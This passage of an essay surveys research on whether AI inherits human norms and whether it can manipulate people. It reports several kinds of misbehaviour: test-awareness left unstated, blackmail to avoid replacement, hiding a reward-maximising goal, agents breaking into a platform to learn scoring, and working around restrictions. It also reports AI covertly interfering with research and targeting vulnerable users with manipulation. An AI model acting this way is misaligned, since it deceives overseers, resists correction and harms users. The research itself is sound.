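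This procedure doesn't directly reward a description for being true or even understandable, so the two copies could in principle settle on a code only they could use. In practice the descriptions read like sensible explanations, probably because both copies start out fluent in human language. The descriptions also became more informative during training in all three Claude models tested. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with other methods. In another test, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and those with access to the descriptions did better.

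This is good evidence that much of a model's unwritten thinking can be put into human words. But like the studies of birds and furniture, it can miss concepts that are foreign to humans. A translation into English will convey such a concept badly or replace it with the nearest familiar one, and a reader may not notice. For example, AlphaZero's plan with the queen might be translated as "regroup the pieces", which is correct but wouldn't teach anyone when to do it.

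Researchers once hoped for a more complete account of a network's mechanisms, built up from its individual parts. One obstacle is that a single unit, or neuron, often seems to respond to several unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks use the same neurons for unrelated concepts when they have more concepts than neurons, which would make individual neurons useless as a guide to what the network represents.

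Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that early networks looked tangled because of ordinary design flaws and weak tools. Researchers could make sense of almost no neurons in the last layer of one well-known image model, but they could make sense of at least 99% after its design was improved, with the same size and training data. He believes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. If he is right, the parts are much less alien than people feared, but knowing what each neuron responds to is still far from knowing what a model plans to do.

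Two leading laboratories have lowered their ambitions for interpretability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving practical safety problems. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026, towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms in full has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving feasible. Lindsey writes that the worry about reasoning that models don't write down makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy tools that inspect their activations directly.

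## Whether AI takes on human norms and motives

Premise 4 of the chimpanzee comparison includes the claim that people couldn't count on a superintelligence to share their norms. Showing that a model understands a norm doesn't answer this claim, because the model may still ignore the norm. For example, researchers could find the concept of a promise in a model's activations without learning whether the model keeps promises.

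### Knowing a rule and following it

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) separated what a model knows from how it acts, using an invented world where AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. They further trained a pretrained model on 190 million tokens of text about a charter for clerks. Under the charter, clerks choose crews by their qualifications and by how little work they have had lately, and price is never mentioned. The model was then trained on 8,192 worked examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew, so a clerk devoted to profit would have made the same choices as one devoted to the charter.

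On new cases where the charter and profit favoured different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Baines and colleagues then repeated the training after changing 164 of the examples (2%) so that the clerk broke the charter to save money. The second model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it could still describe the charter correctly, and it endorsed the charter about as often as the first model did.

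The collapse is understandable, because the other 8,028 examples gave the model no reason to prefer one kind of clerk to the other. The documents did steer the model when nothing contradicted them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, likewise found that two models with identical later training can adopt different values depending on what they were trained on beforehand. A charter for an imaginary sea is also a poor proxy for honesty, which appears throughout pretraining data. Still, a model's endorsement of a norm is weak evidence that it will act on that norm.

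### What models read about AI

Most of the norms in human text are for people. A model that developers have told to act as an AI assistant may imitate the AIs people have written about instead of following those norms, and much of that writing is about machines that deceive their makers and resist shutdown.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pretraining four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. One version trained on ordinary web text. For another, a filter removed about 9% of the documents for discussing AI or portraying non-human minds as sinister, like the murderous computer HAL 9000. The other two trained on ordinary web text plus a small share of synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, which described AIs in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one version and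 well for the other.

Each version then answered 4,174 questions that described a situation and offered two actions. One action was misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers wanted, but would help an AI achieve almost any goal. In one question, an AI is designing its successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own goals, while hiding the latter choice from the people who check the successor.

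Tice and colleagues based 2,671 of the questions on articles and similar sources, and generated thousands of documents about situations like those in the questions. They based the other 1,503 on textbooks and wrote no matching documents, to see whether the effect would spread. The table gives the share of questions on which each version chose the misaligned action. The last column shows the results after Tice and colleagues post-trained all four versions in the same way, on about 2.2 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

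| What the version read about AI | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before post-training | Article questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones, and most of the benefit survived post-training. The model that read good examples led the ordinary one by 36 points before post-training and by 25 points after it. The model that read extra documents about bad AIs also ended up better than the ordinary one, which is harder to explain. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily target behaviour that a model already knows well. But when they added the bad documents only near the end of pretraining,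 the model still chose the misaligned action 42% of the time after the same post-training.

I would put less weight on the middle columns than on the last. Before post-training, the model is predicting which letter follows a description of an AI facing a choice. If it has read thousands of articles in which AIs choose well, it will predict a good choice because it has learned what AIs are supposed to do. The last column is closer to measuring behaviour, but answering a two-choice question has no consequences for the model, and models this small can't do the long tasks in which misbehaviour would matter. Tice and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

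### Whether the effect lasts

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* fills part of that gap. In March 2026, OpenAI researchers trained two copies of a model similar to the company's o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, one copy on the good documents and the other on the bad ones. They then trained both copies, and a third that had not been trained on either set, to reason about mathematics, code and other questions, partly with verifiable rewards. They added no safety training.

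On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies still differed in the expected order, though by less. In more realistic conversations the difference mostly disappeared, and on tasks where the model acted as an agent, the three copies behaved about equally well. The copy trained on text about bad AIs sometimes did better than the copy trained on text about good ones. Behavior also improved during reinforcement learning on every conversational test except one about blackmail, which is some evidence against Byrnes's claim that ruthlessness comes with consequentialist search.

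In Anthropic's tests using fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations. They think that in an unfamiliar setting, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories do. One piece of evidence is that in a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude.

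Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on new documents. Some discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of the character it wants Claude to have, and others were stories about admirable AIs. The model's rate of blackmail in tests fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

The two companies' findings conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic's reinforcement learning in this experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers. The effects of early training text may well last when later rewards favour the same conduct, and fade when they neither favour nor discourage it. If so, what developers reward matters a great deal. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that directly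 rewarding beneficial traits improved conduct well beyond the situations used in training, even when testers tried to undermine it.

Training on the reasons for good behaviour also seems to matter. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests, its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. That looks more like adopting a norm than memorising a list of forbidden acts. But the models still gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", so they had not fully taken on the character whose values they could describe.

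Researchers disagree about how early in training models need to see this material. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from documents added in the last 1% of pretraining. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short first-person reflections on values into about 10% of the web pages in their training data. Models trained on these reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest and made safer choices in unfamiliar dilemmas. Models trained on them only at the end did neither, although they got better at refusing harmful requests.

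A possible explanation is that late reading can teach a model what to do in a kind of situation, while changing its broader priorities takes longer. Minder and colleagues' largest models had only 3 billion parameters and no reinforcement learning, so the results don't establish that values must come first. However, the advantage of starting early grew with scale, from about 4 percentage points in the smaller training run to 19 in the larger.

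### A bad character from bad code

All these experiments tried to make models better or worse by giving them text about good and bad conduct. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues made a model much worse by training it in one bad habit, writing code with security flaws without telling users about them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which had anything to do with code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

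Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI and worked on both studies, described a stranger case in an interview with Qureshi (2026). His team trained a model on 90 harmless facts about someone's life, such as their favourite composer. No single fact identified the person, but together they fitted Adolf Hitler. The model began to call itself Adolf Hitler and talk about expanding Germany, although the training data contained nothing about politics.

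Evans's explanation is that the model changes its idea of the character it is playing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out the general theory. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, and post-training picks out and refines one of them, the assistant. Further training on bad code is then evidence about what kind of character the assistant is.

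Suppose that before this training the model gives a probability of 98.9% to a decent assistant, 1% to one who is malicious in everything, and 0.1% to one who is malicious only when writing code, a rare figure in human writing. Thousands of examples of secretly flawed code practically rule out the decent assistant. The other two would both have written the code, so their ratio stays at ten to one, and the probability of the thoroughly malicious assistant rises to about 91%. Evans stresses that nobody has a full explanation, since networks can also learn very narrow habits.

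Researchers have found traces of such characters inside models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, identifies a pattern of activity for a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern makes a model misbehave, and weakening it restores better behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for the origin of similar patterns. Among the documents most closely connected to the patterns, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

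Emergent misalignment is uncomfortable evidence for the inheritance view. For training on flawed code to lead a model to praise Nazis, the model must have something like the human idea that vices go together in a bad person. *Alignment Pretraining* also reports that training on good text did not prevent the effect.

What an act means to humans seems to matter too. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which a model that learned to cheat on its tasks became more broadly misaligned. The broader misalignment disappeared when the researchers gave the model documents that broke the association between such cheating and bad behaviour.

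The persona account fits less well with the results when developers try to repair the damage. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were seafood dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt described a user bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. In another experiment, models trained to write flawed code were then trained on up to 10,000 examples of good answers. They passed the usual tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the flawed code.

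Assigning probabilities to possible characters can still account for the recipes, because the harmless ones rule out a cook who poisons everyone and leave one who is decent on land and wicked at sea. Hardly anyone in human writing is like that, so if the model is playing a character, it has assembled one to fit its training data. People who rely on their knowledge of human nature to predict a model would not think to test it with a scenario about a fishing trip.

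In mid-2026, Evans guessed that most of a model's sophisticated goal-directed behaviour works through personas, with no hidden alien agent underneath. He named reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly, as a possible exception, because some motivation to maximise reward may be separate from the assistant's character. In Anthropic's cheating experiment, for example, the model sometimes wrote in its chain of thought that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then told the user that its goal was to be helpful.

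### One list of incidents, two readings

Yudkowsky and Soares take incidents such as blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and flattery as early signs of alien drives that nobody asked for. Barnett and colleagues find the same incidents recognisably human, and people do blackmail, cheat and flatter.

Both readings are too easy to apply. A defender can always find a human parallel, since almost every misdeed serves some goal a person might have, and a critic can always answer that the mechanism behind it is strange. Barnett and colleagues' reading of this list is therefore as hard to refute as the theory they criticise.

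A fairer test is to vary the cause that each explanation proposes. If a model learned a behaviour from human text, the behaviour should change when the model is trained on different text, and also when the situation is altered so that it would mean something different to a person. If rewards in training produced the behaviour, it should change with what is rewarded, even in cases where no person would care about the result.

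By this test, the blackmail looks inherited, since new stories and a different name for the AI changed how often models misbehaved. But the model seems to have inherited it from stories about machines, so its conduct may reflect human fears about AI more than human motives. The evidence on cheating is mixed. The spread from cheating to other misbehavior depends on what cheating means to people, but cheating earns reward whatever the model has read, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their documents would prevent it. Both readings predict flattery, because people flatter each other in the training data and reward flattery when they rate answers, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

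The strongest evidence for the alien reading would be an AI that schemes to bring about a world people would find worthless, which is the case Carlsmith said would change his mind. None of the listed incidents comes close to that.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers. Students also like to know how they will be marked, but they want good marks in order to get a degree or a parent's approval. It is hard to say what these agents would gain from a score beyond the score itself. The episode therefore fits Evans's exception better than it fits the behavior of a fictional villain. The fit would be closer if agents kept looking for the scoring rules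 after learning that nothing depended on their scores.

Anthropic reported in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. An impatient employee might do the same, and so might a system rewarded in training only for finishing tasks. Telling these two explanations apart would require varying the reason for the restriction. An employee who learns that a rule protects somebody will usually take it more seriously, while a system trained only to finish tasks would still try to work around it.

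OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. This counts against the idea that human data will automatically keep more capable models well behaved, but it doesn't show whether the problems came from the text the model was trained on or the rewards it was given.

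Some of the misbehaviour that researchers have provoked in simulations came from models acting on moral norms. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models that interfered with research because they objected to it on moral grounds, and models that went behind a user's back to warn the victims of the user's fraud. Most of the models that interfered with the research told the team what they had done, but one often hid it. The researchers were searching for failures, so the rates they found are not a good guide to how common such behaviour is. These cases are still the best evidence here that AI takes on human norms and motives, because a whistleblower's motives are easy to recognise. They are also a reason not to be reassured by that conclusion, since an AI that acts on its conscience can deceive the people responsible for it.

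### Human vices

If AI takes after people, it will pick up their faults as well as their principles. *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI*, a forum post, points out that human text is full of deception, prejudice and the pursuit of power. A model trained on it learns in great detail what morality requires, but also learns that people often put themselves first when the stakes are high. Inheriting human norms and motives, even perfectly, would therefore not make an AI safe.

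The usual reply is that people live with these vices tolerably well. Laws, wages and reputations give selfish people reasons to cooperate, and the police deal with many of those who won't. According to the post, these methods would also work tolerably well on AI of roughly human ability, which human investigators would have a fair chance of catching, but probably not on a superintelligence that can outwit the police and find harmful schemes that no law yet forbids. As evidence, the post cites autocrats, who escape such checks. Most autocracies have gone badly for everyone except the autocrat's circle, and some have ended in mass death.

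People who gain absolute power have usually fought for it, so autocrats are not a fair sample of humanity, and someone picked at random might rule more kindly. But an AI that gained control of humanity would not be a random sample of human character either. If it gained control because training had rewarded winning, it might rule less kindly than human autocrats do.

Ordinary human decency may also be too low a standard well before that point. Evans notes that if a billion people use a chatbot each month, a one-in-a-thousand chance of seriously misaligned behaviour would affect about a million of them. Developers want an assistant that is more reliable than almost any person. They also want a particular kind of good conduct, whereas there are countless ways to behave badly. Evans expects that training a model to behave well in one narrow area would improve its conduct elsewhere, just as the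 effects of bad training spread, but he doubts that this alone would produce the specific character developers want.

The forum post proposes training on text that portrays people as they are, including their selfishness, but keeps the AI distinct from them. The text would also contain a clearly labelled AI narrator that always cares about everyone's welfare and comments on what the people do wrong. The model could then understand greed without learning that it should be greedy. Minder and colleagues' reflections are a small version of this idea, because they add an assistant's judgement to harmful web pages instead of deleting the pages. An AI trained this way would, by design, be less like a person than today's models are. It would have human concepts and an unusually strict selection of human norms.

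## Whether knowing people well makes manipulation easier

Humans can lure a chimpanzee into a crate with fruit or train it to hold out an arm for an injection, but they can't use words to persuade it to give up its forest. An AI trained on human text could try to persuade people this way, because it shares their language and its training data show what makes them trust a stranger, give in to pressure or believe something because they would like it to be true. The training on human data that was supposed to make AI less foreign would then give it a form of power over people that humans never had over chimpanzees.

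The argument has three steps:

- **Prediction.** By learning to predict text, an AI learns to predict people, including how they react to what others tell them.
- **Effect.** It can therefore choose its words by their likely effect, and move people further than honest reasons would.
- **Motive.** Something gives it a reason to do this, such as a goal of its own, a reward in training or an instruction from whoever is using it.

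Any of these steps can fail. An AI may know what people usually do but be unable to predict how one person will respond to something nobody has said to them before. Predicting someone well may also show that nothing would persuade them, as when you know your neighbour well enough to be certain that nothing you said would get her to give you her house. And an AI that could manipulate people might have no reason to do so.

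### Predicting what people will choose

Centaur, a language model tuned to predict choices in psychology experiments, is the most ambitious test of the prediction step. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) took Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices, such as which of two slot machines to play. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

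Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur saw the instructions and a person's earlier choices, then gave a probability to each possible next choice. Its average loss was 0.44, so it typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64% (e^−0.44). Models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments averaged 0.56, or 57%. Llama without the extra training averaged 0.58, or 56%.

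The most relevant result here is that Llama, which had learned only from general text, predicted people's choices almost as well, on average, as theories built for the purpose. The extra training that produced Centaur took only about five days on a single chip. Centaur also seems to have learned something specific to people. In one set of economic games, it predicted 64% of human moves correctly, but only 35% of the moves of an artificial player whose moves had similar statistics.

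Critics doubt that Centaur understands what the participants were doing. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition*, deleted the instructions from four of the experiments or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur still predicted the participants' real choices better than the psychologists' models in all four, although a model that relied on the instructions should have predicted poorly without them and answered "J" when told to. In two of the four, it did so even when it saw only the earlier choices. Some of its accuracy must therefore come from simple patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat earlier choices, though it did better with the original instructions.

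A program that always expects people to repeat their last choice will be right most of the time and wrong whenever they change their minds. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, looked for this weakness by letting Centaur play by itself. One slot machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds the odds swapped. People notice after a few rounds and switch. Centaur shifted only weakly toward the better machine, and in some runs it kept playing the one that now paid out less often. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur played like people when run alone on a different gambling task, but when Namazova and colleagues tried that task, its play differed substantially from people's.

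This gap is serious for a would-be manipulator, who needs to know what will make someone act differently. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) questions whether predicting behaviour explains it, which matters less because a swindler can know that flattery works without knowing why. Choosing between slot machines is also very different from reacting to an argument, so the prediction step needs evidence from conversations.

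### Tailoring words to the person

Thomas Costello and colleagues provided some of the first such evidence in 2024. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then had GPT-4 argue against that evidence in a short conversation. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that belief fell by about 21% and that the effect persisted two months later. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that such conversations also reduce belief when people think they are talking to a human, so the effect doesn't depend on trust in machines.

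GPT-4 was tailoring its words to people's reasons, as a good teacher does, whereas the manipulation argument is about tailoring to their weaknesses. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues came closer to testing that in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). They had 900 people debate a topic for about ten minutes with either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

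When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when they debated a human who lacked it. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this increase would turn a 30% chance into about 44%. When GPT-4 lacked the information, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be luck. Human debaters did no better with the information than without it.

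Testing whether personal data helped GPT-4 requires comparing its results with and without the data. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports an error in that calculation. The corrected estimate is that the data raised the odds by 49%, with a margin of error running from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. The experiment was therefore too small to establish whether tailoring helped at all, although many readers took it as proof that AI can exploit personal data.

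*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports a much larger and more conclusive study, in which 19 models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The study tested three ways of tailoring the conversation to each person: telling the model what the person thought and why, training it on conversations labelled with personal details, and using a second model to pick the replies most likely to persuade that person. Tailoring increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no method increased it by more than 1 point.

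Smaller studies of tailoring have also had mixed results. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), tailored appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in one experiment but not in the other, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. Evidence on tailoring was scarce until recently. Only one of the studies covered by *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) used explicitly tailored messages.

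The figure of 0.43 points, however, measures only what a model gains from having a file on someone before they start talking. The "untailored" models could still read every reply and respond to it, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message. The file also held only basic details, such as age and how the person votes, and someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year has revealed far more.

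They also tested knowledge of people in general, by telling models to use techniques from research on persuasion, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's own moral values, and "deep canvassing", in which a canvasser listens at length before arguing. A plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible worked better than the moral appeals or deep canvassing. Telling models to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction.

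### Thirty-seven claims in a conversation

Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.3 points. When instructed to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions.

This suggested that AI could beat even the best human persuaders just by producing information faster. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for a top prize of £1,000. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, 5.9 points further than professional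 canvassers did and 8.2 points further than members of the public did.

The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one. The AI averaged 294 words and replied almost at once. Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back, let them practise against the AI, and showed them what it would have said in their place. The debaters did not improve significantly. But when the researchers made the AI's replies as short and as slow as a debater's, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

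AI is more persuasive than people in text, but mainly because it can say more. If its advantage came from understanding people better, some of it should have remained when the AI was slowed down, and none did. This result counts against the effect step as the argument states it.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may persuade people a little more. People may take a long list of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, a mental shortcut that a manipulator could exploit. Or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that works on a given person. If so, a persuader who makes 37 claims doesn't need to know in advance which one will work.

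In the *Science* experiments, 81% of the models' claims were more accurate than not, but this share fell when the models were instructed to use facts, from 78% to 62% for GPT-4o and, in one of the experiments, from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model combining everything that made models persuasive would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

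The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of saying more. Telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. People didn't penalise falsehoods either. In the contest with the debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt lied to. People also felt just as well informed by false claims as by true ones.

### From opinions to signatures

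A manipulator usually wants someone to do something, and changing an opinion in a survey commits a person to nothing. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations averaged seven minutes and, compared with a chat about something else, raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

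The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that got the most signatures. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act got more signatures, as did asking for a small commitment before a larger one. A model that could choose among all the methods as it went along added 23.7 points.

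This restores a little support for the argument, because these techniques depend on knowing how people behave and not on giving them reasons. But the best and worst methods were only 7.5 points apart, and the techniques worked mainly on people who already supported the cause. Getting a supporter to sign is useful to a campaign, but it's very different from getting someone to act against their own wishes.

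AI has also persuaded people to give money. The researchers who tested the debaters also ran a fundraising experiment that compared AI with professional canvassers. After a conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had spent seven years fundraising for the charity, raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, while AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

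### Manipulation as opposed to persuasion

None of these experiments separates manipulation from honest persuasion, because a change of mind looks the same on a 100-point scale however it came about. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues tried to separate the two. They count manipulation as a harm even if it fails, because it treats the person as something to steer.

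The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as getting someone to oppose a policy, put money in a risky fictional fund or prefer one fictional food supplement to another. They told some copies to use manipulative tactics and gave others only the goal, with an instruction not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

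Akbulut and colleagues used another model to look for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. In the conversations about policy, the copies told to manipulate used at least one tactic in 30.3% of their replies. The copies given only a hidden goal did so in 8.8%, so the goal alone was enough to produce some manipulation.

However, manipulating more often did not reliably work better. In the policy experiments, both kinds of copy changed people's views more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The instructions to manipulate helped in two other cases, strengthening views people already held about investments and reversing their preferences between supplements. People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged some group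 or cast doubt on people's surroundings. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to guilt because it is already failing to persuade someone.

The results varied widely by subject and differed between India and the other two countries. Gemini was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the copies without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing views less than the cards did. A system that had mastered human weaknesses in general should have done better. Gemini used crude tactics that anyone could list, and they probably backfired sometimes.

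### Learning to please

A model could get a reason to manipulate from its user, as Gemini did. It could also have goals of its own, depending on how AI acquires motives in general. Training can give a model a third kind of reason by rewarding it for how people react.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models by reinforcement learning to earn approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target those users while behaving well with everybody else.

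Even such a small group can influence training, because reinforcement learning compares different replies to the same user. Suppose an honest reply gets a thumbs-up from 70% of all users, while a manipulative one gets it from 95% of vulnerable users but only 10% of the rest. Manipulating everyone would reduce approval to about 12%. Manipulating only the vulnerable would raise it from 70% to 70.5%, which hardly anyone would notice in the overall figures. But among vulnerable users, the manipulative reply's approval rate is 25 points higher, so training strengthens manipulation with them and weakens it with everyone else.

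Training on human text does matter here, because a model has to recognise vulnerable users from how they write in order to target them, and human text is full of examples of lonely, frightened and gullible people. Williams and Carroll also tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad replies. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the manipulation became subtler.

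Their users were simulated, so we can't tell from the experiment how often this would happen with real people. A milder version happened with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and impulsive decisions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI released the new version because users in trials seemed to like it.

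ChatGPT had learned which replies people liked, and training rewarded it for giving them. Nobody had to want it to manipulate anyone, and it didn't need a plan. This is the best real example of all three steps working together, though it led to flattery and not to a loss of control. OpenAI found out quickly because millions of people could see the flattery and complain about it. If the model had flattered only 2% of them, OpenAI would probably have taken longer to notice.

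### Honest help and AI checkers

The same knowledge of people can serve honest purposes. GPT-4 talked people out of conspiracy theories by answering the evidence that had convinced them, which it could not have done without some grasp of human reasoning. A doctor who knows what frightens a patient can use that knowledge to explain an operation better or to sell one the patient doesn't need. So a model's motives matter more when it understands people well, but that understanding doesn't determine what its motives are.

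The language people share with AI also gives them a protection that chimpanzees lack. A chimpanzee lured into a crate can't tell the others that the fruit was bait, but people warn each other about scams, publish transcripts and pass laws about advertising. This protection works better against tricks that many people see than against those aimed at one person in private.

People could also use AI to watch for manipulation. *Risks from AI persuasion* proposes systems that separate manipulative content from useful information, so that people can filter what they read. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a similar tool that flags manipulative messages during a chat. Users can click on a flag to learn which tactic the message uses and what hidden incentive may lie behind it. The project includes an experiment on whether these warnings change how people respond and what they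 believe.

There is good evidence that AI can do part of this job. In the *Science* experiments, a model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and on a sample its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). People in the conversations were poor at noticing falsehoods, so a checker like this would help them.

But a checker that looks for false statements will miss a misleading argument made entirely of true ones, such as a fund manager telling a client only about the good years. The checker also has to be trustworthy. If it comes from the same company as the persuader, or was trained on the same ratings, it may approve the same tricks. Someone less capable than the AI can still benefit from a second opinion, but only if the two AIs don't share an interest in the answer.

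### A few points on a scale

The measured effects fall far short of control. Hackenburg and colleagues reached some participants from the contest with the debaters again five to ten months later. Among them, the AI's average effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had faded from 7.3 points to almost nothing. In the *Science* experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. When the researchers offered people another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could detect no effect.

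Larger models don't seem likely to be much more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using ten times as much computing power in training adds about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. At that rate, raising the effect from 10 points to 50 would take 10^25 times as much computing power. Changes in post-training can matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points. But neither gain is large enough to suggest that a slightly better chatbot will be able to talk people into anything.

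But average effects can hide the cases that matter most. If a model moved 2% of people by 50 points and had no effect on the rest, the average would be 1 point, which would count as a small effect in most of these studies. Someone trying to steal a password also needs to persuade only one employee. If a message has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of working at least once. None of this requires a deep understanding of the victims, but an AI that understood them could better choose whom to approach.

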